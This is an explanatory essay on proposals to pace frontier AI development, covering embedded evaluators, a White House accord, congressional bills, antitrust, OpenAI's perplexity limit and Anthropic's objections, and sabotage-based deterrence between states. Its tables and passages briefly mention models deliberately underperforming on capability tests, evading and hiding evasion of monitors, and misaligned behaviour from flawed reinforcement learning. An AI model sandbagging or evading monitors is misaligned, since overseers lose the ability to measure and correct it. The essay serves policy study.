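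Altman, Musk and Hassabis, who lead Anthropic's main American rivals, expressed support within a day. Altman called the first step a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Supporting the other two steps committed them to less, since neither could begin until others had agreed to it.

The companies also had financial reasons to hesitate. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, the security researcher Connor Martin describes a prisoner's dilemma in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI will slow down without assurance that the other will too. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public, and AI stocks fell in the week of the announcements. Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share offering, while Anthropic went ahead with its own.

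### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic adopted Amodei's first step immediately. The outside evaluators have offices, access badges and company laptops. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that they would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without Anthropic's editorial control. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that six METR employees had received this access. The following month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

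Evaluators can help rivals detect each other's actions sooner only if the companies let them publish the important findings. Anthropic may require narrow redactions, and OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask evaluators to delay publication.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might have helped other developers go faster. METR could disclose that the redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. A rival therefore has to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's.

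The redactions result from a commercial version of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security. Reporting only whether a company had kept to a limit would avoid much of the problem, but neither company has yet given its evaluators an agreed rate of progress to check.

The evaluators also cannot punish anyone. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that banks obey supervisors because the government can impose serious penalties. A company that dislikes an AI evaluator's report risks bad publicity. It could also end the arrangement, though rivals and the public would see that as a warning.

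Anthropic has begun to publish some measurements of its AI development in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Evaluators are to monitor these figures, which Anthropic expects would change if companies coordinated the pace of development. Rivals would learn more from the figures if every company calculated them the same way.

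### The White House accord and the bills before Congress

On 29 September President Trump published an accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary. They include internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

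Those deadlines make it easy to check whether a company has an auditor by the end of the year, but the auditor's value depends on standards that are due a month later. The accord also governs how carefully companies work without limiting how fast they advance, so an audit can find that a company follows its procedures perfectly while it races ahead at full speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

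Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the accord as "morally binding". The accord leaves open the possibility of later legislation. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals in Congress, each of which would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December.

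- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for certain harms. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

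Only the last of these would directly create an enforceable speed limit, and most of its measures would take 18 months to begin. Requiring approval before release would still let a company train a stronger model and use it internally.

### Why antitrust law gets in the way

An agreement between companies would not need to wait for Congress, but it might break antitrust law. Amodei says that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. A good motive may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was unreasonable. AI companies would be making a similar argument if they defended an agreement to delay better models by saying that racing is dangerous.

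Courts are generally more tolerant of joint safety standards, whose benefits they can weigh against any harm to competition. Companies therefore take less legal risk by agreeing on how to test a model than on when to train the next one. They are also allowed to jointly ask the government to impose a limit. A Justice Department promise not to prosecute would help, but customers could still sue for three times their losses. Only Congress could remove that risk completely.

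Altman says OpenAI does not need to wait for an exemption before addressing safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further, calling the industry's request for one "a ruse". They have a point about evaluators, testing and better security, which each company can adopt alone. A mutual promise to slow down is different because each company wants to know that the others are bound before it gives up sales.

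Companies might try to avoid the problem by announcing identical limits separately. This is safer than signing a contract, but a court can still infer a secret agreement from parallel behaviour combined with other evidence. That evidence could include public invitations to adopt a common limit.

### The perplexity proposal

A limit also needs a measure, and in November 2026 OpenAI suggested perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A language model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln *p* over the passage, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and its perplexity is *e* raised to that loss. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 50 percent has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. At 60 percent, the loss falls to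 0.51 and the perplexity to 1.67.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers agree on a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not pass it until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. One possible milestone was a replacement for the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but did not know what they would be.

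On 30 November Altman and Brockman adopted the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which could loosen as safety methods improved. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

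Limiting perplexity has advantages. Perplexity reflects better algorithms as well as more computing power, so a company could not evade the limit by training more efficiently. Developers can measure it during training and stop before they finish a dangerous model. An evaluator with access to the model could also recalculate the score on a secret text, without having to judge how well the model had done a complicated task.

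The pace of AI progress can also change quickly. OpenAI published the scores of 13 models on a sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Going from 0.70 to 0.68 would take 11 months at the earlier rate and about seven weeks at the later one. An evaluator who checked twice a year could miss those seven weeks entirely. The acceleration is uncertain because the sample of code was small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that it may be an artefact of the measurement.

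### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's scores and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

The first is that the score covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not what the model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. The table gives Kaplan's examples, all OpenAI models, as reported in Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) and in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

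| Model | Pretraining loss | Overall capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily cheat. They usually want a model to score well on a test, but under a limit they would benefit from a bad score. They could change the training in ways that make the loss worse without making the finished model weaker. An evaluator might catch some of this by briefly training the model on similar text to see whether its score recovered, but the company would know more about its own methods than the evaluator.

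The third objection is that if a limit covered only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A limit on pretraining could therefore encourage a more dangerous kind of progress, just as the naval powers built cruisers when they could not build battleships.

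Average loss per token is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,200. If one divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their average losses are 0.92 and 0.71. A limit of 0.80 would stop only the second model. A simple remedy is to divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens, though the companies would also have to use the same text.

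Kaplan would keep the loss measure and also measure a model's capability after all training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose limiting the computing power that companies use to make models more capable. Borderline activities would count towards the limit, so a company could not escape it by renaming its research.

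| Measure | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | An evaluator can recalculate it | It misses reinforcement learning, and companies can worsen it cheaply |
| Capability after training | It is closer to what makes a model dangerous | A model may deliberately do badly |
| Ability to evade monitoring | It shows whether people can still supervise the model | A model that evades monitors well may also hide this in tests |
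| AI's contribution to research | It tracks the cause of the acceleration | Experts interpret the same evidence differently |
| Computing power spent on capabilities | It can limit work before a model exists | Someone has to classify the work, and better algorithms need less power |

The measures that track danger most directly tend to be the hardest to check. METR had unusual access to Anthropic, but researchers at both organisations were still very uncertain how to interpret much of the evidence on AI's contribution to research. Pretraining loss is easier to verify but less informative about danger. A limit that applied when a model crossed any one of several thresholds would be harder to evade, but it would also stop more harmless models.

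Publishing the scores was itself a form of restraint, because each company gave up some secrecy. Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's scores would show competitors where it stood, and Kaplan responded in kind 12 days later. Such exchanges can build trust, but they also let close rivals learn that they are close, which can make a decisive race more dangerous in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model.

### How far can democracies slow down?

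Even a perfect agreement between American companies would leave Chinese ones free to continue. Opponents of pacing consider this objection decisive. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) sides with Trump, who has resisted a slowdown and insists that the United States must win the race. Anthropic itself argues that democracies must lead in AI because their political systems can shape the rules that govern it. It also says that democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power.

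Amodei argues that democracies can slow down, but only by as much as they lead. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and reduce their speed by half while Chinese companies continue at full speed. The lead disappears after 12 months, in which the Americans make what would normally be six months of progress, so they gain six months for safety work. If they slow down by only a fifth, the lead lasts 30 months, but they still gain only six months, the same as their original lead.

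Amodei hopes that an extra "year or two" would greatly reduce the danger. A six-month lead can't provide that much time, so the rest would have to come from a larger lead or a slowdown in China. Restricting sales of advanced chips to China might enlarge the lead, but it could also make an agreement harder to reach. If Chinese developers depend on copying American advances, though, an American slowdown would slow them too, and a six-month lead would allow a longer slowdown.

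Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but questions how much a small lead is worth. Advocates of the lead rarely specify which capabilities it covers, how long it must last or how a slightly better model becomes military dominance. Manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too, and Bauschard questions the assumption that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh them all. A lead may still have value, but giving up a few months of it need not be a disaster.

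Amodei ranks possible agreements with China by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require both sides to test models before release. The hardest would limit how fast AI can improve itself. Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage, and he compares such a limit to the treaties that capped missiles but preserved deterrence. Those treaties worked partly because countries could count each other's missile silos by satellite, but satellites can't show how much of a laboratory's research its AI systems are doing.

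China says it favours international rules for AI. Its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) calls for cooperation on safety and shared standards, with a central role for the United Nations, and its government has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. It also wants developing countries to have wider access to AI, and opposes control of the technology by a few countries and companies. These proposals do not include slowing frontier research. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they created no way to check whether either country complied.

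### Would pacing protect the leading companies?

Critics also distrust the companies' motives. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked everyone to slow down. A slowdown could protect the company's position just as it was preparing to sell shares. Karpf does not call Amodei insincere, but argues that his moral concerns conflict with his financial interests and that the industry therefore cannot regulate itself.

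A company may want limits for the reason it gives, as firms do in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, but it could still prefer a rule that favours itself. The design of the limit therefore matters more than the company's motive.

A limit on the rate of progress, which Amodei's second step includes, protects the leader more than a fixed ceiling of the kind Pachocki proposes. Suppose the leader has a capability of 100 and a follower has 80. If each may advance by 10 a year, the leader stays 20 ahead while the limit lasts, but if neither may pass 110, the follower can catch up. Under a ceiling, the leader gives up more than any follower, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium. Followers would still need enough money to reach the ceiling, and expensive audits could discourage new companies from trying.

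### Could threats of sabotage replace inspection?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states may restrain each other without a treaty. A state close to building superintelligence might dominate its rivals or lose control of the system, and either outcome would threaten the rivals' survival. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project first, starting with spying and covert interference and, if necessary, moving on to cyberattacks or physical attacks on data centres. No state would try to build superintelligence, because each would expect this response. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

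This idea is attractive because nobody has to trust a rival, admit inspectors or agree on a measure. It also includes a penalty, which the companies' promises lack. But a state must still know when to attack. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the doctrine assumes. Improvements in algorithms are especially hard to observe.

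Sabotage may also be too mild a penalty. If it only delayed a secret project, the cheating country could repair the damage and try again. Suppose a country would gain 10 units if its project succeeded and lose 1 if rivals sabotaged it. By the formula for deterring a breakout, the project is worth attempting unless rivals have at least a 91 percent chance of stopping it in time. A more destructive attack would deter more, but could start a war.

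False alarms are the other danger. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a rival is running a secret project, and that spies would raise the alarm 80 percent of the time if the project existed and 20 percent of the time if it did not. After an alarm, the chance that the project exists is only 31 percent, so most attacks made in response to an alarm would hit an innocent country. Inspectors could reduce that danger by letting an innocent country prove it had no such project before anyone attacked, so a threat of sabotage works better with inspection.
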